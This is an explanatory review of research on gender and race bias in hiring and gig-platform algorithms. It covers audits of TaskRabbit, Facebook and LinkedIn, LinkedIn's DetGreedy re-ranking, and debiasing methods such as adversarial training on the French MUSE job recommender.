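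On TaskRabbit, white women and Black men ranked lower than white men with similar ratings, experience and recent activity. Black women ranked higher than comparable white men, so the results don't fit a simple pattern of bias against women or Black workers. The groups that ranked lower also varied by city. Some of the differences were large enough for a customer to notice. According to Mic's *Data shows race and sex bias is costly for gig economy workers*, white men's average position was 6.5 out of 15 and Black men's was 7.4.

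Customer feedback could be one reason some groups appeared in lower positions on TaskRabbit. White women received 10% fewer reviews than white men with similar experience, and Black workers received slightly lower ratings than white workers. If the algorithm learned from ratings or clicks, it could have reproduced customers' preferences in its rankings. Hannák and colleagues considered this more plausible than deliberate bias, but they did not know what data the algorithm used.

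An audit of Fiverr found no link between workers' search rank and their gender or race. This is weak evidence that the ranking was fair, because none of the other characteristics measured predicted rank either, not even customer ratings. Black workers received about 38% fewer reviews than white workers after adjustment for other characteristics, so a fair ranking would not have guaranteed them as much work.

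### Job advertisements on Facebook and LinkedIn

Employers also pay social networks to show job ads. The employer chooses a target audience, and an algorithm decides who in that audience sees the ad. If most of the people who see it are men, the algorithm may be biased, but there are other possible reasons. More men may have been online that day, other advertisers may have paid more to reach women, or more men in the audience may have had the right qualifications.

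Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, paired advertisements instead of people. They ran two at the same time for jobs that need similar qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women. For example, Domino's and the grocery service Instacart both hire delivery drivers, but pizza delivery employs mostly men and Instacart mostly women. If men make up a larger share of the audience for the Domino's advertisement than for the Instacart one, neither differences in qualifications nor the number of men online can explain the gap.

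Imana's team found a statistically significant gender skew on Facebook that qualifications could not explain. They found no such skew on LinkedIn, though the test could have missed a small one. The LinkedIn result concerns paid advertisements, so it does not contradict the later finding about LinkedIn's candidate search, which is a different system. The team's 2024 follow-up, cited by Behzad and colleagues, found that Meta's delivery of education advertisements could also be biased.

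### Do small gaps add up?

If the jobs recommended to women advertise 0.2% less pay on average, the gap stays at 0.2% whether a woman sees 20 jobs or 2,000. A small gap in rank also stays the same percentage. If women rank 4% lower than similar men, a woman who would otherwise have appeared on the first page of 100 searches appears on about 96 of them. Over a career, this is a steady disadvantage.

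However, an average reveals little about what happens to one person. At the rates in the Chinese audit, a woman who receives 1,000 job recommendations misses about 124 that an otherwise identical man would see and gets about 124 others instead. Most of these swaps probably make no difference to her, but she might have taken one of the missing jobs. In a candidate ranking, a drop of one or two places usually matters only if it moves someone off the first page.

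Small gaps can also grow through a feedback loop if a board treats women's applications for the jobs it showed them as evidence of what women want. The growing gap in wording on the Chinese boards is consistent with such a loop, although six weeks is a short time and the profiles always followed the board's suggestions. Zhang and Kuhn add that researchers could make the same mistake by concluding that men and women prefer different jobs when they have only seen different advertisements.

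None of these audits measured effects on pay or employment. A 0.2% difference in the pay of recommended jobs would lead to a 0.2% difference in wages only if people took jobs at random from their lists. Job seekers also use keyword searches and personal contacts, which could reduce the effect of the recommendations or add to it.

### Do the findings apply to other platforms?

The audits do not support a general figure for bias on hiring platforms because they measure different things, including pay, rank and group shares, in different countries and over about ten years. The two most important Chinese findings, a large overlap between men's and women's lists and a direct effect of gender, come from job boards that may legally use gender as an input. A platform that does not use gender directly could have a smaller gap, or a larger one if its data contains strong proxies for gender.

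The direction of the bias also varies. The gaps that researchers found between men and women more often favoured men, but Black women on TaskRabbit and women in LinkedIn searches for human resources managers did comparatively well. The older results may no longer apply, because LinkedIn and other companies now score candidates with language models. Researchers have begun to audit these models with paired CVs.

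A platform can test its own ranking more thoroughly than an outsider can, because only the platform has the necessary outcome data. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, a 2021 paper that tried its method on a LinkedIn algorithm called InstaJobs, uses such data to compare people in neighbouring positions. If the ranking is unbiased, the person in the higher position should on average do at least as well on the outcome that the algorithm is meant to predict. If women placed just below men regularly do better than those men, the algorithm is ranking women too low. This method avoids having to guess which differences between CVs are relevant, but the outcome itself may be biased, so a ranking that accurately predicts recruiters' prejudiced choices could still pass.

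## How does re-ranking make a candidate list representative?

Geyik and colleagues built the best-known method of re-ranking candidates for fairness, which LinkedIn Recruiter uses. It sets a minimum number of places for each group near the top of the list and moves people up when their group is about to fall short. In LinkedIn's test, this made almost every list representative, but the published results do not show whether recruiters then contacted a different mix of men and women.

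### A minimum at every length

For a group with target share p, the method rounds the exact share of the top k places, p × k, down to get a minimum and up to get a maximum:

floor(p × k) ≤ group members in the top k ≤ ceil(p × k)

The rule applies to the first k candidates for every k, because recruiters stop reading at different points. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from XING, a job platform used mostly in German-speaking countries. A search for economists listed one woman first and then nine men, so a recruiter who stopped after ten profiles would have seen 10% women, although women were 27% of the top 40.

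With two groups, a minimum for women is also a maximum for men, so meeting both minimums is a strict test. There are 210 possible orderings by gender of the six men and four women in the ten-candidate example, and only 64 meet both minimums at every length. A platform that shuffled the ten candidates at random would therefore fail about 70% of the time, so one failure is weak evidence of bias.

### DetGreedy on the ten-candidate list

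The algorithm that LinkedIn deployed is called DetGreedy, short for "deterministic greedy". It sorts each group by score and then fills the list from the top, one place at a time:

1. If a group would fall below its minimum at this place, DetGreedy adds that group's best remaining candidate. If several groups would, it takes the one whose next candidate has the highest score.
2. Otherwise, it adds the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that is still below its maximum.

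| New place | Women required by this place | Candidate added | Score | Old place | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Man | 0.95 | 1 | Highest score |
| 2 | 0 | Man | 0.93 | 2 | Highest score |
| 3 | 1 | Woman | 0.86 | 5 | Minimum for women |
| 4 | 1 | Man | 0.91 | 3 | Highest score |
| 5 | 2 | Woman | 0.82 | 7 | Minimum for women |
| 6 | 2 | Man | 0.88 | 4 | Highest score |
| 7 | 2 | Man | 0.84 | 6 | Highest score |
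| 8 | 3 | Woman | 0.78 | 9 | Minimum for women |
| 9 | 3 | Man | 0.80 | 8 | Highest score |
| 10 | 4 | Woman | 0.75 | 10 | Minimum for women |

Women now hold two of the top five places, which matches their target, so their skew in the top five rises from -0.69 to 0. The selection-rate ratio for the top five rises from 0.38 to 1. NDKL, which combines the deviations at all list lengths, falls from 0.31 to 0.19, and nearly all of the remaining 0.19 comes from the two men at the top of the list.

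The re-ranked list keeps 99.8% of the original's value on normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a common measure of ranking quality. NDCG multiplies each candidate's score by the attention weight of their place, adds up the results and divides by the total for the best possible order. Re-ranking still disadvantages some candidates. The man who scored 0.88 drops from fourth to sixth, so a recruiter who contacts only the top five will miss him.

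### Why women still get less than their share of attention

Women's share of exposure rises from 29% to only 33%, although they are 40% of the candidates, because DetGreedy adds each woman at the last place the rule allows. The rule rounds the minimum number of women down, so they make up 40% of the list only in the top five and the top ten. Their share is lower at the other eight lengths, and the shortfall is largest in the first two places, which attract the most attention.

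The rule's minimums and maximums would also allow women to hold the first, third, sixth and eighth places, which would give them 48% of the exposure. DetGreedy instead gives women the lowest places the rule allows because, wherever the rule leaves a choice, the next man has a higher score than the next woman. If the model scores women too low, that bias still determines who gets those places.

The published DetGreedy algorithm compares men's scores with women's whenever no group is about to fall below its minimum, as happens at six of the ten places in the example. Behzad and colleagues instead describe DetGreedy as always taking the best candidate from the most underrepresented group, which would mean it never makes this comparison.

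The gap in exposure shrinks on longer lists. Women are always less than one place short of their exact share, and one place matters much less in a list of 100 than in a list of three.

### More than two groups

A platform may want to balance age as well as gender, which means treating each combination as a separate group. DetGreedy can then fail. Suppose younger men and younger women each have a target of 40%, and older men and older women each have a target of 10%. If an older man and an older woman have the two highest scores, DetGreedy puts them first and second. The top three must also include a younger man and a younger woman, but only one place is left.

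Geyik and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with two or three groups, as long as each has enough candidates. With three groups, one group can be ahead of its exact share, but by less than one place, so the other two are behind by less than one place in total. The next place adds less than one to that total, so it stays below two, and both groups could be due a place at once only if it reached two.

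They also propose three algorithms that handle more groups:

- **DetCons** looks ahead. When no group is about to fall short, it favours the group whose next minimum comes soonest, whatever the scores.
- **DetRelaxed** does the same but rounds these deadlines to whole places, which produces more ties, and settles the ties by score.
- **DetConstSort** waits until a group's minimum rises, adds that group's best remaining candidate at the next empty place, and then moves the candidate up past people with lower scores. It stops before it would push anyone below the last place that keeps their group's minimum.

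The choice of algorithm can matter even with two groups. On the ten-candidate list, DetRelaxed puts a woman second because the minimum number of women next rises at third place, before the minimum number of men rises at fourth. Women take second, fifth, seventh and tenth place, with 36% of the exposure instead of 33%. DetConstSort gives the same list as DetGreedy.

Geyik and colleagues compared the algorithms in simulations with two to ten groups, using a million random ranking tasks for each number of groups. DetGreedy preserved ranking quality best but missed more minimums as the number of groups grew. The other three never missed one, although only DetConstSort has been proven never to do so. The simulations drew every group's scores from the same distribution, so they show how the algorithms handle chance imbalances. They provide little evidence of how much ranking quality is lost through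 re-ranking when a model consistently scores one group lower.

### FA\*IR, an earlier method with a looser rule

FA\*IR, published two years before LinkedIn's paper, also sets a minimum for every list length, but it gets the minimum from a statistical test. Zehlike and colleagues compare the list with one produced by tossing a weighted coin for each place. If the target for women is 40%, the coin gives no women in the first four places 13% of the time and none in the first five 8% of the time. With a threshold of 10%, a list may therefore have no women in the top four but must have at least one in the top five.

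| Women required | By place, LinkedIn's rule | By place, FA\*IR (10% threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 |

FA\*IR would leave the ten-candidate list unchanged because its first two women are already in fifth and seventh place. The full method is even less strict. Testing a list at many lengths gives a fair list many chances to fail, so Zehlike and colleagues lower the threshold to compensate. For a list of 100 with a 40% target, the threshold falls to about 2%, and the list does not need to include a woman until eighth place.

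FA\*IR corrects an imbalance only when chance is an unlikely explanation for it. LinkedIn's rule also corrects imbalances that could be due to chance, so every list reflects the makeup of the candidate pool. Geyik and colleagues preferred this rule partly because it is easier to explain than a statistical test.

FA\*IR also protects only one group. It sets no maximum for that group, so if women are the protected group, it never moves a man up because women hold too many places. Zehlike and colleagues expect users of the method to know already that the original ranking is unfair, and to base the target on a law or a voluntary commitment.

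Their measure is useful for any re-ranking method because it shows each person's loss, which an average over the whole list would hide. A person's loss is how far the lowest score among the people ranked above them falls below their own score. In the DetGreedy list, the man who scored 0.88 has the largest loss, 0.06, because a woman who scored 0.82 is ranked above him.

### The 2018 test on LinkedIn Recruiter

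LinkedIn tested DetGreedy for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users. A randomly chosen half saw re-ranked lists, and the other half saw candidates in order of score. The scores came from a model that LinkedIn had trained to predict successful hires.

For each search, the system used inferred gender to count the men and women who matched the recruiter's criteria, and took their shares as the target. It then applied DetGreedy after each of LinkedIn's two scoring passes, because re-ranking only at the end could not have restored women whom the first pass had dropped. Re-ranking after either pass cannot add candidates whom retrieval missed.

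| Measure | Ordered by score | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew, top 100 | -0.259 | -0.011 |
| Messages sent | Baseline | Within about 1%, not significant |
| Messages accepted | Baseline | Within about 1%, not significant |

By the MinSkew measure, the worse-off gender's share of the top 100 rose from about 77% of its target to about 99%. LinkedIn then introduced re-ranking for all Recruiter users worldwide.

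The evidence that the lists changed is very strong, because LinkedIn assigned users at random and the effect was large. A list counts as representative here only if it meets the minimum for both genders at every length. A random order often fails that test, so the 33% does not mean that two-thirds of the original searches were biased. The improvement therefore comes from removing both bias and chance imbalances. DetGreedy should meet the minimums in every search with enough men and women to fill the places. The paper does not explain why 5% of searches still failed, but some may have run out of candidates of one gender.

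The message counts show that re-ranking did not noticeably reduce recruiters' activity or candidates' willingness to reply. A large drop would probably have ended the project. However, the counts do not show whether women benefited. If recruiters sent 1,000 messages both before and after the change, the total would be the same whether the number sent to women rose from 300 to 380 or stayed at 300.

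Geyik and colleagues do not break down messages sent or accepted by the candidate's gender, and they do not report interviews or hires. The results for the lists also do not show which gender gained, because MinSkew gives a value for the worse-off gender in each search without identifying which gender that is. In searches where women were overrepresented, some of the people who moved up must have been men. The LinkedIn test alone cannot show whether DetGreedy's lists change the choices people make, but other researchers have since tested this.

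### Why LinkedIn changed the list instead of the model

Geyik and colleagues give mainly practical reasons for correcting the finished list. The same component works with any model, so engineers do not have to redo the correction each time they replace a model or build a similar product. It can also run after the platform's other rules. For example, LinkedIn removes candidates who already work at the recruiter's company, which could unbalance a list that was representative when the model produced it.

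They also found it harder to remove bias from the data or the model, because many features act as proxies for gender and the features change over time. They describe re-ranking as a "fail-safe" that can work alongside such efforts.

The main objection to re-ranking is that it leaves the biased scores in place. MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn's job-matching AI was biased. The company's solution?* (2021) reports that LinkedIn's algorithms ranked people partly by how likely they were to apply for a job or respond to a recruiter. The algorithms referred more men than women because men are often more aggressive in looking for new jobs. LinkedIn added a second program to counteract the results of the first.

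Re-ranking of this kind changes how many women appear near the top, but the model's scores still determine which women they are. DetGreedy keeps the candidates within each group in their original order. If the model penalises career gaps, a mother who took two years off still ranks below the women who score higher because they have no gap. The places that re-ranking gives to women go first to those the biased model penalised least. A man with the same gap gets no help and may drop a place or two.

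In *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking*, Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo (2018) dispute another assumption behind re-ranking, that the original order is the most accurate one and any move towards fairness must make it worse. If the scores underrate a group, correcting them can make the ranking more accurate. They propose instead adding a penalty during the model's training whenever the protected group gets less average exposure than the other group. In their experiments, this gave better results than FA\*IR on both relevance and equal exposure, and in some cases reducing the exposure gap also improved relevance. The experiments covered expert search and student performance, so they do not show that the same would happen with recruiters' searches.

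They also argue that changing results by group after scoring is legally riskier than considering group effects while designing the model. Which approach is riskier depends on the country's discrimination law.

### Adjusting scores for equal opportunity

LinkedIn researchers later developed a method that changes the scores but still leaves the model alone. Nandy, DiCiccio and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Fairness via Post-Processing in Web-Scale Recommender Systems*, start from people who received a positive response in the past, such as a click or an invitation. They treat these people as the qualified ones and replace each new score with its percentile among the qualified people in the same group:

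new score = share of qualified people in the same group who scored at or below the old score

Suppose half of the qualified women scored 0.78 or less, and half of the qualified men scored 0.84 or less. A woman with a score of 0.78 and a man with a score of 0.84 would both get a new score of 0.50. After the change, qualified women and qualified men have the same distribution of scores, so any cut-off selects the same proportion of each. This satisfies equal opportunity, using a positive response as a proxy for being qualified.

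Because of position bias, a simple count of past responses would leave out many qualified people who ranked low. Nandy and colleagues give more weight to responses that lower-ranked candidates received. If a person who would get a response in first place has a 29% chance of getting one in tenth, each response in tenth place counts as about 3.4. This method assumes that position has the same effect for every search and every candidate. If recruiters read further down the list when they search for nurses than when they search for engineers, the weights will be wrong for both.

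DetGreedy brings every list close to a target share, whereas Nandy and colleagues' method has no target share and equalises scores over many searches, so one list may still have few women near the top. Their method also relies more on past behaviour. If recruiters seldom responded to women with career gaps, few of those women count as qualified, and the method does little to raise their ranking.

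Re-ranking can, however, correct a model that consistently underrates a group. In a simulation by Nandy and colleagues, the original scores rated one group too highly compared with the responses its members would get. As the researchers moved from these scores to the new ones, a larger share of recommendations received a positive response. The fairer ranking was also more accurate in this case, which Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo had argued was possible.

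Nandy and colleagues ran their live test on suggestions of people to connect with, where the existing model tended to favour frequent users of the site. The test did not involve hiring or gender. The method raised the number of invitations sent to infrequent users by 5.72% and the number they accepted by 4.85%, with no significant change in either figure for frequent users. A stricter version, which also equalises scores among people who received no positive response, produced smaller gains of 2.77% and 2.26%.

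Unlike the Recruiter test results, these include separate figures for the group that the correction was meant to help, and they show that the extra exposure led to more invitations. LinkedIn could have published the same comparison for messages to men and women, since its system already inferred candidates' gender to set the targets.

### What LinkedIn does now

LinkedIn's public description of its approach has changed since 2019. According to Behzad and colleagues, a 2023 paper from the company divides the work into equal treatment by its AI systems and fairness in the product as a whole. For the AI systems, LinkedIn checks whether a score means the same thing for different groups and looks for the causes of any difference. It explores corrections that do not use demographic information, and says it uses that information cautiously when it believes doing so is justified. DetGreedy uses gender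 in every search, so under this approach LinkedIn would have to justify it as an exception.

Behzad and colleagues could not tell from the documents they reviewed whether LinkedIn still uses DetGreedy. Some of the papers on LinkedIn's ranking system are several years old, and the researchers warn that the system may have changed. They think LinkedIn probably still makes some correction by gender, because the imbalances they found near the top of the list shrank further down. This is weak evidence, because the gender mix of any list approaches that of the whole pool as the list includes more of the pool, and six of the eight searches with the most complete data returned fewer than 200 people.

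The results near the top suggest that DetGreedy was not working as published. With a target of 30% women, it would put at least seven women in the top 25, so MinSkew could not fall below about -0.07, but the audit found an average of -0.36. Rounding does not explain the gap, because women were still underrepresented after the researchers subtracted the shortfall that whole numbers make unavoidable. Some of the gap could arise because LinkedIn infers gender differently from the auditors, its target includes people whom the auditors' cheaper subscription hid, or that subscription uses a different ranking.

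Thier (2022), in *Corporate America is still too male*, reported that LinkedIn had also launched "Diversity Nudges", which alert a recruiter when the gender mix of a talent pool is unbalanced and suggest changes to the search filters. Re-ranking is limited because it takes the recruiter's criteria as given. A nudge can lead the recruiter to drop a requirement that few women meet, but only if she sees the nudge and acts on it. Behzad and colleagues did not see a nudge in any of their searches.

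## What happens when group information is removed from the data or the model?

Unlike re-ranking, debiasing changes a model's scores. In tests on past data, it has removed most of the gender gap in the pay and hours of recommended jobs, with a small loss of accuracy. These tests do not show whether anyone would apply for a different job as a result.

### Deleting the attribute

The simplest option is to delete the gender field, but proxies for gender remain. In *Closing the Gender Wage Gap*, Rus, Luppes and colleagues (2022) measured how well these proxies predict gender, using about 900,000 CVs from DPG Recruitment. The CVs had no names, company names, dates, addresses or contact details, and the researchers represented each one as the average of its word embeddings. A model trained on these averages could still tell women from men with an AUC of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance.

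### Rebalancing or rewriting the training data

Suppose a training set contains 800 men and 200 women who were hired. A developer can balance it by discarding 600 of the men or by counting each woman four times. The first option throws away data, and the second makes the model depend heavily on a few women. Neither option changes which jobs the women were hired for, so if most of them were hired as secretaries, the model still learns to associate women with secretarial work.

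Experiments with balancing groups have had mixed results. *Debiasing Career Recommendations with Neural Fair Collaborative Filtering* (Islam, Keya and colleagues, 2021) discarded users from the larger group in a system that recommends college majors. The gender disparity in its recommendations fell by 44%, but the share of people whose real major appeared in the top ten dropped from 40% to 32%. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Job Ranking Systems Using Job Advertisement Neutrality* (Kumar, Masoudian and colleagues, 2025) gave more weight to the rarer gender in each occupation. The job recommender became slightly less accurate, and the difference in accuracy between men and women grew from 0.117 to 0.126.

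Developers can also replace gendered words in the text with neutral ones. Rus's team did this for words such as "she" and "he" in CVs and job advertisements, then trained new embeddings on the result. To test the new embeddings, the team matched each of 10,000 CVs with the most similar vacancy and compared the pay. Before the change, the jobs matched to women paid €1,680 a year less than those matched to men. After the change, the gap was €1,900, and gender was almost as easy to predict as before (an AUC of 0.93).

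One reason may be that the list had only 11 pairs of words, in Dutch and English. A longer list might do better, but few people call themselves "she" in their own CV. Most of the information about gender is in ordinary words that describe jobs, skills and interests, and a developer cannot replace all of those without making the CV useless.

### Adding a fairness penalty

A model learns by adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its loss, which is a measure of its errors. A developer can add a penalty for unfairness:

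total loss = recommendation loss + λ × unfairness

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much accuracy to trade for fairness. When λ is zero, the unfairness term has no effect. That term can be any measure that can be calculated during training. Zehlike, Diehn and Castillo used the gap in exposure between groups, while Islam and colleagues used the difference in how strongly the model recommends each career to women and to men.

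Islam's team combined the penalty with a correction to the embeddings. Their model first learned an embedding for each person from the Facebook pages that person liked. These likes can reveal gender, because women are more likely to like the page for Barbie dolls, for instance. The researchers subtracted the average embedding of men from the average embedding of women and scaled the result to length 1. This gave them a gender direction, v, which they removed from each person's embedding, p:

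p′ = p − (p · v)v

If an embedding had only two numbers, and the average woman and the average man differed only in the first, removing that difference would mean setting the first number to zero. A woman at (0.9, 0.7) and a man at (0.1, 0.7) would both move to (0, 0.7), so the model would treat them alike. This also deletes anything else the first number encoded, such as an interest in health care, and it can leave behind information about gender that does not show up in the averages.

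The table shows the results for recommending college majors to Facebook users. The disparity is the logarithm of the ratio between men's and women's scores, averaged over all majors, so zero means equality.

| Model | Real major in top ten | Gender disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from page likes and majors together | 40% | 0.785 |
| Same, with equal numbers of men and women | 32% | 0.442 |
| Learns from page likes first, then majors | 56% | 0.376 |
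| Same, with gender direction removed | 56% | 0.359 |
| Same, with gender direction removed and penalty added | 55% | 0.302 |

The largest improvement came from training in two steps, which was not a fairness correction. Each person has only one or two majors, so a model that learns everything at once tends to memorise chance patterns in the data (overfit), which can exaggerate stereotypes. The two fairness corrections then lowered the disparity from 0.376 to 0.302, or from a typical ratio of about 1.46 to 1.35. They had a larger effect in a second test, which predicted people's occupations from the films they had rated. The disparity in that test fell from 0.188 to 0.083 with no loss of accuracy.

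The loss in accuracy was small partly because the researchers chose the value of λ that gave the fairest results while reducing accuracy by no more than 2%. The data are also very different from a hiring platform's, since Facebook likes and film ratings contain no qualifications, vacancies or employers.

### Training against an adversary

A penalty needs a formula for unfairness. Adversarial debiasing replaces the formula with a second model, the adversary, which tries to guess each person's gender from the recommender's internal representation of them. The recommender tries to make good recommendations while keeping the adversary's guesses poor:

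recommender: minimise (recommendation loss − λ × adversary's loss)

adversary: minimise adversary's loss

The minus sign means that the recommender benefits when the adversary makes mistakes. Training alternates between the two models:

1. The recommender converts a batch of job seekers and jobs into representations and predicts which pairs will match.
2. The adversary guesses gender from those representations, and the training program adjusts the adversary to guess better.
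3. The program then holds the adversary fixed and adjusts the recommender, rewarding it for accurate predictions and for representations that mislead the adversary.
4. The cycle repeats with a new batch, so the adversary looks for whatever clues to gender are left.

For example, suppose the recommendation loss is 0.30 and the adversary's loss is 0.40, and that ignoring career gaps would raise them to 0.32 and 0.60. With λ = 1, ignoring career gaps lowers the combined loss from -0.10 to -0.28, so the recommender stops using them. With λ = 0.01, it raises the combined loss from 0.296 to 0.314, so the recommender keeps using them.

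Developers need to know or infer each person's gender to train the adversary, but the finished recommender, unlike DetGreedy, does not need it.

Some developers use a shortcut called gradient reversal, which trains the recommender and the adversary in one pass by flipping the adversary's corrections before they reach the recommender. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) applies it to the kind of embeddings newer hiring systems use, and examines whether adversarial training can replace removing gendered words or should supplement it. The researchers deliberately trained on gender-biased scores and kept unbiased scores for checking the rankings. Real platforms rarely have unbiased scores, so they usually have to judge a debiased model against the same biased records the model learned from.

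An adversary's failure to recover group information does not prove that the information is gone. The adversary may be too weak, and a larger model trained later on the same representations might recover it.

### A French recommender trained on hires

*Fairness in job recommendations* (Bied, Gaillac and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed test on real job seekers' data. It studies MUSE, a job recommender developed with the French public employment service. The data cover 1.2 million job seekers, 2.2 million job advertisements and about 286,000 hires in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region from 2019 to mid-2022. The service was not using MUSE to issue recommendations at the time.

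MUSE is trained on hires because a hire shows that both the job seeker and the employer were interested. Its retrieval stage selects 1,000 advertisements for each person, and a second model scores them. MUSE never receives gender, but a separate model predicted it with about 88% accuracy from profile features such as education, desired pay and occupation.

Bied's team compared the top job that MUSE recommended to each woman and each man registered in one week of 2022. They calculated the raw gaps, then the conditional gaps between women and men with the same search criteria (such as desired pay, occupation, contract, hours and commuting time) and qualifications (such as experience and skills).

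To estimate a conditional gap in pay, they trained one model to predict the pay of the recommended job from a person's criteria and qualifications, and another to predict from the same information how likely that person was to be a woman. They then compared what the two predictions missed:

pay − predicted pay = τ × (1 if a woman, 0 if a man − predicted probability of being a woman) + error

τ is negative if women are recommended lower-paid jobs than their criteria and qualifications predict. This comparison only works where similar men and women exist, so the researchers excluded the roughly one-third of job seekers whose gender the model could predict with more than 95% confidence.

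| Jobs recommended to women, compared with men | Raw gap, all job seekers | Conditional gap, comparable job seekers |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised pay | 2.3% lower | 0.4% lower |
| Weekly hours | 2.9 fewer | 0.4 fewer |
| Distance from home | 0.5 km nearer | 0.4 km farther |
| Permanent contract | 4 percentage points less often | 1.4 points less often |
| Occupation with under 20% women | 41 points less often | 3.3 points less often |
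| Fit with the person's own criteria (0 to 1) | 0.028 lower | 0.011 lower |

The researchers calculate that search criteria and qualifications leave 17% of the pay gap unexplained. That figure compares the conditional gap among comparable job seekers with the raw gap among all job seekers, a third of whom are not comparable. Among comparable job seekers alone, the raw gap is 1.6%, and about a quarter of it is unexplained.

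The conditional gaps also depend on the statistical model. When Bied's team used a different machine-learning method for the two predictions, the pay gap was 1.0% instead of 0.4%, and the gap in hours was 1.0 instead of 0.4. They describe the results as consistent, but only the direction of the gaps stayed the same.

### Does MUSE add to existing inequality?

To find out whether MUSE widens the gaps in its training data, the researchers compared two jobs for each person hired during the test period: the one MUSE would have recommended and the one the person took. All the gaps in this table are between women and men with the same search criteria and qualifications.

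| Women compared with men | Job they took | Job MUSE recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised pay | 1.0% lower | 0.5% lower |
| Weekly hours | 1.1 fewer | 0.7 fewer |
| Distance from home | 1.7 km nearer | 0.5 km farther |
| Permanent contract | 3.4 points less often | 2.7 points less often |
| Occupation with under 20% women | 14.1 points less often | 5.8 points less often |
| Fit with the person's own criteria | 0.019 lower | 0.022 lower |

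MUSE did not widen the gaps in pay, hours, contracts or occupation. It significantly narrowed the gaps in hours and occupation, but the difference in pay could be due to chance.

Among people whose applications the researchers could see, women applied for jobs that paid 1.2% less than those men applied for. Similarly, MUSE recommended jobs to women that paid 1.1% less than those it recommended to men. If applications show what people want, this suggests that the recommendations reflect job seekers' choices more than employers' prejudice.

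Distance does not fit this account. Women applied for jobs 4.3 km nearer to home than men with the same criteria did, but MUSE failed to learn this preference and recommended jobs to women that were 0.5 km farther away.

A recommender that reproduces existing gaps without widening them can still be unfair, because any discrimination by employers shaped the hires it learned from.

### What the adversary changed

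Bied's team then trained the scoring stage of MUSE against an adversary, using four values of λ. The gaps in this table are raw gaps among hired people with comparable profiles, so their starting values differ from those for all job seekers. Recall at 20 is the share of people whose new job was among MUSE's top 20 recommendations.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
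| Gap in log wage | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Gap in weekly hours | 1.94 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Recall at 20, everyone | 0.351 | 0.346 | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.335 |
| Recall at 20, women | 0.366 | 0.360 | 0.361 | 0.356 | 0.348 |
| Recall at 20, men | 0.333 | 0.330 | 0.329 | 0.327 | 0.320 |
| Adversary's accuracy | none | 85% | 78% | 57% | 53% |

As λ rose from 0 to 1, the log-wage gap fell from 0.012 to 0.001 (about 1.2% to 0.1%), and the gap in weekly hours fell from 1.94 to 0.31. Recall fell from 0.351 to 0.335, with a larger drop for women (0.018) than for men (0.013). For every 1,000 women who were hired, 18 fewer would have seen the job they took among their top 20, compared with 13 fewer for every 1,000 men.

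These are offline results from past data, and no job seeker saw the debiased recommendations. Recall also treats every past hire as the right answer. If a woman took a part-time job because nobody had offered her a full-time one, a system that recommends the full-time job instead scores lower on recall, even though she might have preferred that job. The loss in recall therefore measures how far the recommendations moved away from past hires, and some of that change may be harmless.

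Nearly all of the improvement appears at the smallest penalty, λ = 0.001, when the adversary could still predict gender 85% of the time. At λ = 1 its accuracy was 53%, no better than always predicting "woman", yet the gaps were hardly any smaller. If the gaps shrank because information about gender had disappeared, they should have kept shrinking as the adversary's accuracy fell. Bied and colleagues do not explain this. The result could mean that a tiny penalty is enough, but a platform would be wise to repeat the experiment before relying on it.

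The remaining gap in hours may come partly from retrieval, which the researchers did not debias. The results include only the gaps, so it is unclear whether women's recommendations improved or men's got worse.

### A smaller pay gap, or worse matches?

Rus and colleagues found an even larger effect on pay. They trained embeddings of CVs and vacancies to predict which of 21 industries each job seeker was interested in, while training an adversary to predict gender. The annual pay gap in the best-matching jobs fell from €1,680 to €180, which was no longer statistically significant. However, gender was still fairly easy to predict, with an AUC of 0.82.

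The embeddings also became less informative about what people wanted. A model using the debiased embeddings identified only 21% of the industries that job seekers had chosen, down from 37% with the original ones. Overall accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, but this figure is misleading because most people choose only a few of the 21 industries, so a model that nearly always predicts "not interested" is usually right.

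A recommender can close a pay gap by recommending unsuitable jobs. If it picked a vacancy at random for each person, the average pay of the recommended jobs would be the same for women and men. Rus's team had no data on which recommendations suited people, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from poorer matches. The average pay of recommended jobs rose by €1.78 an hour for women and €1.06 for men. The researchers regard this as a benefit, but it would also happen if the system recommended senior jobs to unqualified people.

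The overall average does not show how the gap changed at the median or within each field. The median gap, between the typical woman and the typical man, grew from €0.22 to €0.33 an hour. Among people interested in law, the average gap fell from €3.90 to €0.19, but in education and research a €1.39 advantage for women became a €1.41 advantage for men. Some of these groups are small, so part of the change may be due to chance.

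MUSE is stronger evidence on this point because Bied's team could check its recommendations against the jobs people took. Recall fell by only about 5% of its original value, so most of the correct matches remained.

### Can a model ignore gender and still be unfair?

Kumar, Masoudian and colleagues argue that methods like these often don't address the problem that matters, because making women's and men's embeddings similar can remove gender information from a model without making it work equally well for both groups. They measure the gap in performance as the difference between women and men in NDCG, here the accuracy of the top ten recommended jobs.

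Their alternative leaves the candidate's gender out of the correction and looks at the job advertisement. They start by swapping the gender in a candidate's biography and finding the words in the advertisement that contribute most to the change in score. Each word gets a bias score, and an advertisement's neutrality is:

neutrality = 1 − average bias score of its biased words, weighted by how often they appear

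The system then re-ranks each person's top ten jobs by neutrality. With a recommender based on the language model BERT, this reduced the accuracy gap from 0.117 to 0.065 and raised accuracy from 0.812 to 0.870. A second language model gave similar results. Kumar's team also tried adding a neutrality penalty to the training loss, but that lowered accuracy to 0.744 and slightly widened the gap, from 0.117 to 0.124.

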